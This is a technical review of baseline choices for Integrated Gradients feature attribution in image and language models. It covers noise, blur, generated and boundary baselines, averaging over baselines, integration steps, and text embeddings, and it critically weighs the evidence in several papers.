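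Shih and colleagues give an example in which blurring is likely to mislead. They trained a classifier to distinguish apples from oranges and expected it to rely on colour, since both fruits are round. Black and white baselines often assigned credit to the background, while blurred baselines mostly highlighted the edges of the fruit, as if the classifier relied on shape. The researchers judged the maps by eye, and their expectation about colour is plausible but isn't a measurement of what the classifier used. The edge pattern still follows from the arithmetic, because the smooth skin of an orange is nearly the same colour as its blurred copy. Blurring suits questions about texture and outline but is a poor way to find out whether a network uses colour.

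### Random noise

A uniform noise baseline consists of values drawn at random from the valid range, so it contains no objects and favours no particular colour. But in a single draw, the noise falls within 0.05 of a medium pixel value about one time in ten, and the pixel then gets little credit regardless of its importance. Another draw affects different pixels, so the resulting map is speckled and hard to reproduce without the random seed. Noise therefore makes more sense as a distribution of baselines to average over than as a single baseline.

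Preprocessing can also spoil a noise baseline. Noise drawn between 0 and 1 in ImageNet-normalised space has red values that correspond to original values between 0.485 and 0.714, so it contains no dark or very bright pixels. Drawing the noise first and normalising it afterwards avoids this problem.

Gaussian noise centred on the input gives the baseline x′ = x + ε, where each εᵢ is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then −εᵢ, which does not depend on the pixel's colour, so black pixels are as likely to get credit as white ones. But the sign of each attribution also becomes random. If a pixel's average gradient is 2, a noise value of 0.1 gives an attribution of −0.2, and a noise value of −0.1 gives +0.2. Displaying absolute values, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* does, hides the signs, but the sizes still depend on the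 random noise.

If σ is small, the whale is still visible in the baseline, and IG attributions account for the difference between the network's scores for the photograph and a grainy copy of it. If σ is very large and values are restricted to the valid range, the baseline approaches uniform noise. It's hard to think of a question for which a single such draw would be the best comparison.

### The nearest point on the decision boundary

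None of these baselines depends on the network. The boundary point that Morasso and colleagues recommend does. Each step of their search moves part of the way towards a random training example, and the fraction of the distance it covers is

|p − 0.5| × γᵏ

where p is the predicted probability of one class, k is the step number and γ is a constant of at most 1. If p is 0.9, the first step covers 40% of the distance. If p is 0.6, it covers 10%.

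Morasso and colleagues also propose looking separately at the two numbers that IG multiplies. They call the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ the Delta and the average gradient along the line the Cumulated Gradients. Suppose a model predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain measurements. A patient's hippocampus is 0.8 units smaller than in the baseline, and the average gradient is −0.5, so its attribution is (−0.8) × (−0.5) = +0.4. The positive product means that the hippocampus supports the diagnosis, but you need the two factors to see that it does so by being small, and that a larger one would lower the score.

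With any baseline, this separation helps explain why an attribution is zero. If Delta is zero but the average gradient is large, the cause is baseline blindness. If Delta is large but the average gradient is zero, the feature had no net effect along the line. For the killer whale, a map of the average gradients would show whether the network responds to the black skin.

The evidence for the baseline itself is weaker. The tests used small networks and synthetic data, including simulated brain images in which only 53 of the 5,290 features carried information about the class. The networks were 97.9% to 99.5% accurate. The search found the same boundaries as SplineCAM, an existing method that computes them exactly for two features. This agreement confirms that the search finds the boundary, but it doesn't show that a boundary point gives better attributions than another baseline.

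Photographs pose a further problem, because every point the search visits is a weighted mixture of real images and may look like a multiple exposure. The argument that the search always ends at the boundary also has a smaller flaw, because it assumes that steps shrink to zero only when p reaches 0.5. If γ is below 1, the steps also shrink as the step count grows, and the search can stall before reaching the boundary.

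### A generated image of another class

For a contrast between two classes, the simplest baseline is the training image of the other class that is closest to the input. Shih and colleagues found that even the closest image usually differs a lot from the input, and that its own features sometimes appeared in the attributions. Their alternative, GANMEX, generates a new image that changes the input only as much as the other class requires. Formally, it looks for the image x′ that minimises

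‖x − x′‖ − log R(x′) − log S(x′)

where R(x′) is the probability that the image is realistic and S(x′) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the other class.

GANMEX approximates this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. It adapts StarGAN, an existing system for converting images from one class to another. Training rewards the generator for four things:

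- The discriminator takes the new image for a real one.
- The classifier assigns the new image to the chosen class.
- Converting the new image back to its original class restores the input.
- The new image stays close to the input, pixel by pixel.

StarGAN normally trains its own network to judge the class, but GANMEX uses the classifier being explained and keeps it fixed. GANMEX also adds the closeness term. In a test on coloured digits, the generator without this term could change a digit's colour, although colour was unrelated to the label.

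To explain why a handwritten digit is classified as a 0 and not a 6, GANMEX creates a baseline image by keeping the C-shaped stroke that both digits share, erasing the upper right part and closing the lower loop. IG then assigns attribution only to pixels that differ between the original image and this baseline.

Shih and colleagues argue that subtracting the other class's probability from the score does not produce a real contrast if the baseline is black, because that probability stays near zero along the whole line from the baseline to the image and so adds almost nothing to the attributions. This is right for probabilities, but a logit can change substantially while its probability stays near zero, so a difference of logits may still be informative.

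To measure the benefit, they used images made by pasting objects onto background scenes. The attributions should fall on whichever part differs between two classes, the object or the scene. They divided the average size of the attributions in the shared area by the average size in the differing area, so a lower ratio is better.

| IG baseline | Objects differ | Scenes differ | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
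| Zeros | 0.711 | 2.440 | 1.591 |
| Closest training image of the other class | 0.850 | 1.254 | 0.852 |
| Random training image of the other class | 0.610 | 1.074 | 0.846 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 | 0.747 |

GANMEX does best in every column, but the margin is small when the scenes differ. Its ratio there is 1.027, so the unchanged object still received slightly more attribution per pixel than the changed scene. The measure also favours GANMEX because a baseline that copies the shared area makes xᵢ − x′ᵢ close to zero there, which keeps the attributions small whether or not the classifier uses that area.

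A second test partly addresses this. Shih and colleagues replaced the weights of a digit classifier with random numbers, one layer after another. With a baseline of zeros, the IG maps still showed the shape of the digit after the classifier had stopped working, but with GANMEX baselines the maps broke up. The maps also barely changed when the researchers trained a GAN that used its own network to classify images, so it matters that GANMEX uses the classifier in training. But GANMEX's baseline image also changes when the classifier does, so the test can't show how much of the change in the maps comes from the classifier's gradients.

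The main drawback is having to train a new generator for each classifier. Shih and colleagues report that the quality of the generated images depends on the number of classes, the number of training images per class, the image size and the difficulty of the task. They leave open how to make the method work well for classifiers with many classes, such as ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

### A uniform prediction in place of an image

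*FRInGe* specifies the reference as a prediction instead of a picture. The reference is equal probability for every class, or 0.001 each for a thousand classes, which represents a network with no preference. The method then finds its own route from the input to an image with that prediction:

1. It takes the square root of each predicted probability. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, so they define a point on a sphere of radius 1.
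2. It draws the shortest arc on the sphere from this point to the point for equal probabilities, and marks waypoints along it.
3. It changes the image in small steps so that the network's prediction follows the waypoints.
4. It multiplies the gradient of the class's logit by the change in each pixel at every step, and adds up the results.

The image at the end of the route serves as the baseline, and it need not look empty. In a simplified variant that only followed the waypoints, the prediction became much less certain while the image looked almost the same. Such an image is similar to the adversarial baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues warn about. FRInGe therefore penalises rough, speckled changes, which pushes the route towards smoother images.

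FRInGe's developers compared it with ten other methods on 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six networks. For their main measure, they restored pixels to a blurred image in order of attribution. A map scores higher if the network's confidence returns quickly and in proportion to the attribution restored. FRInGe scored 0.597 on ResNet-18 and 0.761 on Inception-v3, compared with 0.443 and 0.673 for ordinary IG, and it had the highest average on five of the six networks. On plain insertion and deletion tests, it scored worse on all six than Blur IG, which follows a path of gradually blurred images, but those tests also use blurring and may favour Blur IG. Since FRInGe changes the path along with the reference, the comparison can't isolate the benefit of the uniform prediction.

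FRInGe often stops short of its reference. It limits how far the image can move in each step, because long steps make the sum of gradients inaccurate. Even without this limit, ResNet-50's final prediction was on average only about as spread out as a uniform distribution over 90 classes, instead of 1,000. With the limit, the sum of the attributions for ResNet-50 differed from the change in score it should equal by 42% on average. The error for ResNet-18 was 1%. Users of ordinary IG usually aim for less than 5%.

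FRInGe was also 4.7 to 22.3 times slower than IG with 300 steps across the six networks. On an NVIDIA H100, one attribution for ResNet-50 took 45 seconds with FRInGe and 9.5 seconds with IG. For ResNet-152, the times were 319 and 15 seconds. A variant, FRInGe-B, reduces the computation by treating all classes other than the explained one as a single class.

FRInGe doesn't require the user to choose a baseline image, but it has six numerical settings, which the developers tuned for each network on some of the same photographs they used for the comparison. The maps were most sensitive to the limit on step length and the strength of the smoothing. Aiming for equal class probabilities is also a choice of reference, and the paper notes that a user could aim for a tie between two classes instead.

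### Matching the baseline to the question

| Baseline | Question it suits | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Black | What does the image contain that an empty dark frame does not? | No credit for black pixels |
| White or another plain colour | How does the image differ from a frame of that colour? | No credit for pixels of that colour |
| Dataset mean | What is unusual about this image? | Little credit for objects of average colour |
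| Maximum distance | Did another baseline hide a pixel because of its colour? | The object stays visible as a negative |
| Blurred copy | Which outlines and textures matter? | Little credit for smooth areas, and the result depends on σ |
| Uniform noise | How does the image differ from one with no pattern? | Random blind spots that change with each draw |
| Gaussian noise around the input | How does the image differ from a grainy copy? | Random signs |
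| Nearest boundary point | What small change would leave a two-class network undecided? | Evidence only from synthetic data |
| GANMEX | Why this class and not that one? | A new generator for each network, and difficulty with many classes |
| FRInGe | Why this prediction and not an even spread over all classes? | Slow, and may stop well short of the even spread |

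## Averaging over many baselines and setting the number of steps

If several baselines suit the question equally well, the user can compute IG from each and average the attributions. The user then has to decide which baselines to include and how many, and usually has to compute more gradients.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, which is the average of IG over a baseline distribution D. IG is already an average over positions α on the line from baseline to input, so the combined method is an expectation over two random quantities:

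EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

Here x′ comes from D, and α is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This form leads to a cheap estimate:

1. Draw one baseline and one position on its line.
2. Compute the gradient at that single point and multiply it by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
3. Repeat k times and average the results.

Each new baseline costs one gradient, whereas a full IG calculation might use 50 or 100 for each baseline.

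Completeness holds on average:

EG₁(x) + EG₂(x) + … + EGₙ(x) = f(x) − E[f(x′)]

The attributions now add up to the score minus its average over the baselines. If the score is the probability of one class among a thousand equally common ones, and the baselines are training images, that average is roughly 0.001, so the attributions add up to almost the whole score. For a network that separates two equally common classes, the average is roughly 0.5.

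Erion and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use during training, where they penalised networks for undesirable attributions. One draw per training example was enough, because the randomness averages out over thousands of training steps. Explaining a single prediction takes more draws, because there are no training steps to average over. Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for the maps they display, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses 500.

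In a benchmark on synthetic data with correlated features, expected gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 measures, but usually by a small margin, such as 3.73 to 3.67. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007. Their test treats the 18 measures as independent, but all of them are variations on keeping or removing the top-ranked features, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

### Averaging attributions and averaging baselines

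Averaging the attributions from several baselines differs from computing attributions from the average baseline. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ at the input (2, 3) shows the difference. From the baseline (1, 1), x₁ increases by 1 while its gradient, x₂, rises from 1 to 3 and averages 2, so x₁ gets an attribution of 1 × 2 = 2. Similarly, x₂ increases by 2 while its gradient, x₁, rises from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5, so x₂ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3.

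| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Average of these two results | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 2.625 | 3.125 | 5.75 |

The results differ because x₁ and x₂ rise together across the two baselines. Adding the baselines (0, 1) and (1, 0) makes the two features vary independently, and the attributions averaged over all four baselines are 2.625 and 3.125, the same as for the midpoint. Neighbouring pixels in photographs also vary together, so when the network responds to combinations of pixels, averaging over training images can give a different map from using the dataset mean as a single baseline.

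For a linear model, averaging attributions over many baselines gives the same result as using the average baseline. The attribution of a feature with coefficient wᵢ is wᵢ times (xᵢ minus the average baseline value). A pixel whose brightness equals that average still gets zero attribution, because the attributions from darker and brighter baselines have opposite signs and cancel. Averaging therefore reduces baseline blindness, the zero attribution of features that match the baseline, but does not always remove it.

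Averaging can also hide disagreement between baselines. For the linear model 2x₁ + 3x₂ at (4, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of 8 and 3, while (3, −2) gives 2 and 9. The averages, 5 and 6, are nearly equal, even though the two attributions are far apart under each baseline. Users should look at the spread across baselines as well as the mean, because a wide spread may mean that the set mixes baselines that suit two different questions.

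### Training data or noise

With baselines drawn from the training data, the user can compare the input with typical inputs. Each baseline is realistic, although the mixtures of baseline and input on the line between them are not. This method requires access to the training data, which may be private. The baselines also contain objects of their own, which leave traces in the attribution map, but averaging over many baselines blurs the traces of any one object.

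Using noise as the baseline means comparing the input with images that have no pattern, and it requires no data. The noise is drawn independently for each pixel. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* conjectures, without testing it, that this independence helps to explain the smooth maps of SmoothGrad, an older method that averages attributions over noisy copies of the input. In a photograph, a pixel's neighbours nearly determine its value, so a network can rely on any one pixel in a group. Independent noise breaks that link, which may spread credit over the whole group.

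Baselines drawn from Gaussian noise centred on the input are a poor choice even after averaging. The attributions have random signs, so they largely cancel over many draws. What remains reflects how the score curves near the input (plus some clipping at black and white), which is rarely what the user wants to know.

The same article compares the distributions on 1,000 correctly classified photographs by deleting the highest-ranked pixels and tracking the logit. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the alternatives. In a second test, which deleted a box around each map's centre of mass, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than a random map, probably because most photographs have their subject in the middle. These results favour averaging, but they don't show whether training images or noise work better.

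### Separating the baseline from the path

Many recent methods change IG's path as well as its baseline. Some use a generative network, which learns to turn noise into realistic images. They run the generator backwards to find the noise that corresponds to the input, then follow the generator's curved path back to the input. These methods often score better than IG with a black baseline, but because they change both the baseline and the path, we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

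Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, separate the two by writing any path as a straight line plus a deviation:

γ(t) = (1 − t)x′ + tx + ξ(t)

The deviation ξ(t) is zero at both ends of the path, so it doesn't change the total attribution, f(x) − f(x′), which the baseline x′ fixes. It can only move credit between features, and only if they interact. For example, if f(x) = x₁ × x₂ and the path runs from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the straight line gives each feature 3. If x₁ moves first, its gradient is zero while it moves because x₂ is still 0, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 6.

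They tested the separation on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 1,480 pictures of cats and dogs, and 1,020 pictures of flowers. For each dataset they used two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer PVT-v2-B2, which makes six settings. They explained the correct class's logit, using only images the classifier got right. The benchmark has 15 attribution methods and nine metrics. Five metrics test whether attributions predict the effect of changing pixels, three test whether high attributions fall on the object, and one tests whether the map changes when the user asks about another class.

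The metrics quoted most often below are deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels in order of attribution and averages the class probability as it does so, so a lower score is better. Insertion restores pixels in the same order, and a higher score is better.

Kavak and Wachinger compared the generated path with three controls for each of two generators, a flow model called PixelDiT and an OpenAI diffusion model. The first control keeps the generated starting image but draws a straight line from it to the input. The second also shuffles the starting images, so that each input gets a start computed for a different photograph. The third uses no generator. It draws every colour value of the baseline from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then clips the values to the range from −1 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which leaves about a third of them at one extreme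 or the other.

| Start and path | PixelDiT deletion | PixelDiT insertion | Diffusion deletion | Diffusion insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated start, generated path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Generated start, straight line | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.137 | 0.334 |
| Shuffled start, straight line | 0.125 | 0.342 | 0.127 | 0.342 |
| One Gaussian baseline, straight line | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.127 | 0.347 |

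Straightening the path barely changed these scores for PixelDiT and improved them for the diffusion model. Kavak and Wachinger ran 48 statistical comparisons for each generator across all nine metrics and six settings. For PixelDiT, the straight line was significantly better in 10 and significantly worse in 13. For the diffusion model, it was significantly better in 33 and significantly worse in 3. PixelDiT's curved path had its most consistent advantage on a metric that correlates attributions with the effect of changing groups of pixels.

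More surprisingly, shuffling the starts between images improved the deletion score in all 12 combinations of setting and generator. Shuffling should have worsened the score if it mattered that each start was computed for its own image. The simple Gaussian baseline did about as well as the shuffled starts, which suggests that the generators had mainly been a compute-intensive way to add noise.

Kavak and Wachinger next averaged IG over 16 Gaussian baselines. The table gives the mean scores over the six settings.

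| Method | Nominal gradients per image | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 100 | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Expected gradients, training images | 100 | 0.174 | 0.372 |
| IG, one Gaussian baseline | 100 | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Nine random paths from one Gaussian baseline | 100 | 0.114 | 0.398 |
| Sixteen random paths from one Gaussian baseline | 1,600 | 0.099 | 0.417 |
| IG averaged over sixteen Gaussian baselines | 1,600 | 0.090 | 0.458 |

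Among methods that work on both classifiers, using sixteen Gaussian baselines also ranked first on five of the other seven metrics and second on the remaining two.

### How much of the gain comes from the baseline?

Averaging over sixteen baselines takes sixteen times as many gradients as using one, but the extra computation can't fully explain the improvement over black-baseline IG. A single Gaussian baseline uses the same number of gradients as the black baseline and still cuts the deletion score from 0.264 to 0.127. Going from one Gaussian draw to sixteen lowers it further, to 0.090, and accounts for most of the rise in the insertion score.

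The case against varying the path is less clear. With 1,600 gradients, sixteen baselines beat sixteen random paths from one baseline on all nine average scores. But with about 100 gradients, nine random paths from one Gaussian baseline beat a single straight line on both deletion and insertion, though they did worse on most of the other metrics. The benchmark doesn't include the natural comparison at this budget, which is nine Gaussian baselines with 11 steps each. Kavak and Wachinger's conclusion that path design is overrated therefore rests on the 1,600-gradient comparison.

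The benchmark also does not show that noise is better than training images, because expected gradients, which uses training images as baselines, had the smaller budget and sampled one random position on the line from each baseline instead of covering the full line. Compared with a single Gaussian baseline on a similar budget, expected gradients did worse on deletion but better on insertion, and better on three of the nine metrics overall.

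The five metrics that change pixels replace them with the dataset's average colour, which is close to the mid-grey on which the Gaussian noise is centred. Kavak and Wachinger chose this fill to avoid favouring black, but it may favour the Gaussian baseline instead. A plain mid-grey baseline would have been a useful control, since for a linear model it gives the same attributions as the average over this noise. Without it, the benchmark can't show how much of the gain comes from the noise and how much from moving away from black.

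Some of the evidence does not depend on the fill. The pixel with the highest attribution lay on the object in 85% of images with sixteen Gaussian baselines and 71% with a black one. The averaged maps also changed more when the researchers computed attributions for a different class. However, the absolute value of the plain gradient got the best insertion scores for ResNet-50 on the flowers (0.221, against 0.155 for sixteen Gaussian baselines) and on the pets (0.396 against 0.299).

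There is good evidence that a black baseline is a weak default for colour photographs and that averaging over noise improves on it. The evidence would be more convincing with a second fill and a grey control.

### The case for curved paths

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, argue that the straight line is itself a source of noise. They found that gradients along it can be large even where the score hardly changes. These gradients point in similar directions at neighbouring points on the line, so they don't cancel, and irrelevant pixels accumulate attribution.

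Guided IG chooses its path one step at a time. At each step it finds the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute gradients and moves only those towards their final values. It moves pixels with large gradients later, when the gradients may have become smaller. The user can also set anchors, points on the straight line that the path has to pass through. Guided IG satisfies completeness, but still gives zero attribution to any pixel that equals its baseline value. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps for one image have to run in sequence, whereas ordinary IG can run them in parallel.

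Kapishnikov and colleagues varied both the path and the baseline. They measured how well the attributions separated regions that people had marked as relevant from the rest of the image, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for Guided IG with 20 anchors.

| Images | IG, black | IG, two random baselines | Guided IG, black | Guided IG, two random baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
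| ImageNet | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.696 | 0.704 |
| Open Images | 0.557 | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.617 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.833 | 0.791 | 0.863 | 0.792 |

On the two sets of ordinary photographs, changing the path helped a little more than changing the baseline. On the retinal photographs, random baselines made both methods worse. The retinal sample has only 165 images, but it suggests that Kavak and Wachinger's result, which comes entirely from ordinary photographs, may not hold for other kinds of image.

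The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark, Guided IG with a black baseline also did well at placing attributions on the object, but it did poorly on insertion, scoring 0.261 against 0.277 for ordinary IG. A method's attributions can fit the object more closely without better identifying the pixels the network uses. Kavak and Wachinger tested Guided IG only from black, so how well a guided path works with many Gaussian baselines remains an open question.

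Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, give a different argument for using paths from a generative flow. They want a rule for choosing the path that doesn't depend on hand design or on the gradients of the network being explained. Their rule is to look for the flow that carries a distribution of noise to the distribution of real images with the least total movement. Such a flow assigns each image its own starting noise.

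Their main experimental claim is stability, which they tested by training flows from three random seeds and comparing the resulting maps. A second round of training, which makes the paths straighter, raised the correlation between feature rankings from 0.66 to 0.88. This improves flow-based attribution, but a black baseline gives the same map every time, so stability alone is a weak reason to prefer a flow. On deletion with removed pixels set to zero, their method averaged 0.456 against 0.670 for IG on small CIFAR-10 images, and 0.184 against 0.188 on faces, though scores vary a great deal from image to image.

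Zhang and colleagues concede that in the ideal case each image's path is a straight line, so their method becomes ordinary IG from a specially chosen baseline. They also tried a straight line between the same two endpoints and found comparable results, slightly better on deletion and slightly worse on insertion. The two sides therefore largely agree about curvature, but still disagree about whether each image needs its own matching baseline. Kavak and Wachinger's shuffling test is evidence against that need, although they used different generators from the ones Zhang and colleagues trained.

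Averaging may also explain the results of DiffIG, which uses a diffusion model to steer its paths. According to Kavak and Wachinger, DiffIG's published results show that it keeps 96% to 99% of its best score without the steering, and that averaging over more paths improves the score substantially.

### Giving some baselines more weight

Expected gradients treats every draw from the distribution equally. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, argue that some baselines suit a given image better than others and should count for more. Their method works in four steps:

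1. Compute IG from each baseline.
2. For each resulting map, remove pixels in order of attribution until the score has halved, and count them.
3. Give each baseline a weight proportional to 1 divided by its count.
4. Add up the weighted maps.

If three baselines need 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 pixels, their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The attributions then sum to the score at the input minus the weighted average of the baseline scores.

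Tran and colleagues used six baselines: black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two images of random noise. Across seven image classifiers, weighting improved the deletion score by 27% on average compared with averaging the six equally. This is partly circular, because the method gives more weight to maps that do well at deletion, the same measure used to judge the result. Their other measure, the overlap between high attributions and the object's outline, has no direct link to the weights. It rose from 0.407 to 0.455, or about 12%, which is better evidence that the weighting is useful.

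The method took 3.45 seconds per image, compared with 0.60 seconds for the equal average. Its weights also vary between images, so one photograph's attributions may be mostly relative to black and another's mostly relative to white. A user who wants to compare photographs, or who has a particular alternative in mind, is better off with fixed weights.

### Setting the number of integration steps

For a single baseline, the number of steps is a question of numerical accuracy. The common range of 20 to 300 steps may be too low for a highly nonlinear network, and Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The usual check is the completeness gap:

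gap = |sum of attributions − (f(x) − f(x′))| / |f(x) − f(x′)|

If the gap is above about 5%, the user should increase the number of steps and repeat the calculation. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap for their flow-based paths fell from 19.3% with 10 steps to 5.3% with 50 and 1.3% with 200. Other networks and paths will have different gaps, so it's better to measure the gap than to copy a number of steps.

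The placement of the steps also affects the result. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into equal intervals and take the gradient at the end of each. For x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), 10 steps give each feature 3.3 instead of 3, a gap of 10%, and 20 steps give 3.15. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval, gives exactly 3 with any number of steps. Kavak and Wachinger used this rule for their Gaussian baselines.

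A small gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in score doesn't guarantee accurate attributions, because errors can cancel. For x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the correct attributions are 1 and −1. Evaluating the gradient at the right end of each of ten steps gives 1.1 and −1.1. These sum to zero, as they should, but each is off by 10%. The percentage gap is also undefined here, because the input and baseline have the same score. Doubling the number of steps and checking whether the individual attributions change is a safer test, and it works both when errors cancel and when the scores are equal.

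### Setting the number of baselines

Drawing baselines from a distribution adds a second source of error, because a different random sample of baselines would give different attributions. Halving this error requires four times as many draws.

The sampling estimator of expected gradients is especially noisy because it picks a random position on each line as well as a random baseline. For x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), with baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally likely, the correct attribution for x₁ is 2.5. After 100 draws the typical error is about 0.14, or 5.5%, and reducing it to 1% takes roughly 3,000 draws. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports the same pattern for photographs, where expected gradients took more samples than IG to satisfy completeness.

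A user with a fixed number of gradients has to divide them between baselines and steps. Computing gradients at many steps along each line lets the user check the completeness gap for each baseline, but leaves fewer baselines. Computing one gradient per baseline, at a random position on its line, covers more of the distribution but adds noise. A reasonable compromise is to take the fewest steps that keep the gap below 5% and use the remaining gradients for more baselines. No specific number of baselines is well supported. Kavak and Wachinger tested only one and sixteen Gaussian draws, so their results can't show where the benefit levels off.

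The best way to check whether there are enough baselines is to repeat the calculation with new random draws. If the two maps rank the important features differently, the user should double the number of baselines and try again. The standard error of each feature's average attribution is the standard deviation of its attributions across baselines divided by the square root of the number of baselines. If a pixel's attributions have a standard deviation of 0.4 over sixteen baselines, the standard error is 0.1. An average attribution of 0.15 is then too uncertain to interpret, while one of 0.8 is much larger than the standard error. More draws reduce the standard error but not the standard deviation, which measures how much the attribution depends on the baseline.

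## Choosing baselines for text, tables, signals and medical images

A black or blurred photograph is an imperfect baseline, but a user can see what it leaves out. A sentence, a loan application or a temperature map has no obvious blank version. A user can set a medical image to black, but black may be the sign of disease that the network detects.

### Text and the all-zero embedding

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. IG treats each number as a feature and computes an attribution for it. The user adds these up to get one attribution per token, and can also add up the token attributions for a word split into several tokens.

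The usual baseline for text sets every embedding to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues chose it because unimportant words tend to end up with short embeddings in training, so a zero vector can stand for a word with no importance. They acknowledge that it isn't a valid input, because no word has this embedding. In their translation model, they kept the markers for the start and end of the text and set everything else to zero. IG then attributed the German "und" mostly to "and", and "Morgen" mostly to "morning". They used the same baseline for a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and found that the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

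The argument from length is weaker for the many current models that rescale each embedding to a standard length before the first attention layer. With a zero baseline, every point on IG's line is the final embedding multiplied by α. Rescaling makes the point at α = 0.01 practically the same as the one at α = 1, so much of the change in score may happen very close to zero, where evenly spaced steps can miss it. Users of such models should check the completeness gap closely.

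A more general problem is that the points between two embeddings don't match any word. Halfway from an all-zero baseline to a ten-word sentence, the model receives ten vectors, each half of a word's embedding. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, warns that such inputs may have no clear meaning, or a very different meaning from the original sentence.

### Padding, masks and real prompts

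Instead of a zero embedding, the baseline can be an embedding the model already has, such as that of the padding token. Padding is added to shorter texts to make all texts the same length. Models normally ignore it, so its embedding may not represent missing content.

The mask symbol is a better candidate in models trained to fill in hidden words. Training replaces a word with the mask completely, never with a mixture such as 40% mask and 60% word, so the model is trained only on the two ends of the line from mask to word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* wrongly describes the whole line as a path of states that the model was trained on.

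For models that generate text, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-sequence token as the baseline because it is always defined and, according to the paper, neutral. Its neutrality is doubtful because the token marks the end of a text. A prompt made only of these tokens is also unlike ordinary training text.

Using real prompts as baselines avoids meaningless endpoints. *XU-RS* (2026) explains a language model's uncertainty about its answers to medical exam questions, using expected gradients with training questions as baselines. Because IG compares texts position by position, the method truncates longer baselines and pads shorter ones. It also keeps the original prompt's attention mask, which tells the model which positions to read, so the model reads the added padding as if it were text. The seventh token of one question also has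 no particular relation to the seventh token of another. Real prompts probably work best as baselines when they share a template and differ only in a few slots.

### Paths made for text

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) keeps the endpoints but replaces the straight line with a path that passes near the embeddings of real words. This preserves completeness, but the search for nearby words makes the method slow.

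Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word at a time from the baseline to its actual embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. Enguehard also recommends the mask token in place of padding. The method gives up completeness, and its attributions for whole words turn out to be familiar. When only one word moves, the attributions of that word's numbers add up to

f(sentence) − f(sentence with that word replaced by the baseline token)

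This is the result of occluding the word by replacing it with the baseline token. A user who wants only one number per word can therefore skip the integration and run the model one extra time for each word.

### Evidence on text baselines

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of baselines for text. The researchers used a version of RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words, that had been fine-tuned to rate how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. They compared baselines of zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens and the mean of all embeddings on 4,735 tweets, film-review sentences and sentences from stories about verbal abuse. They measured how much the output changed when they removed the words with the largest attributions, and how closely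 it matched the original output when they kept only those words.

Three of the four baselines performed about equally, and the mask was slightly but significantly worse. The mask also had the smallest completeness gap, so numerical error doesn't explain its result. It may have done worse because tuning on complete sentences weakened what the model had learned about masks. Aghababaei and colleagues chose zeros because the model's output for zeros was closest to neutral at most text lengths, and they recommend 300 steps.

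They also tested Sequential IG, which took 4.66 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 for ordinary IG. It did better only on texts of up to ten tokens, and only when the test removed the top words. An advantage would be expected there because removing the top 20% of ten tokens means removing two, and Sequential IG measures the effect of removing one. They left out Discretized IG because earlier results on RoBERTa had shown no consistent improvement.

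Studies of larger language models compare IG with other methods more than they compare baselines. *GrAInS* (2025) reports that IG from a mask or zero embedding gave more reliable attributions than plain gradients or SmoothGrad, for both language models and models that also take images. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, propose methods that need no baseline because they use only the gradient at the actual text. On six models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, two of these methods beat established gradient-based methods in 10 of 12 token-removal tests. Their attributions measure only the size of a token's influence, so they have no sign and don't add up to a difference in the model's score.

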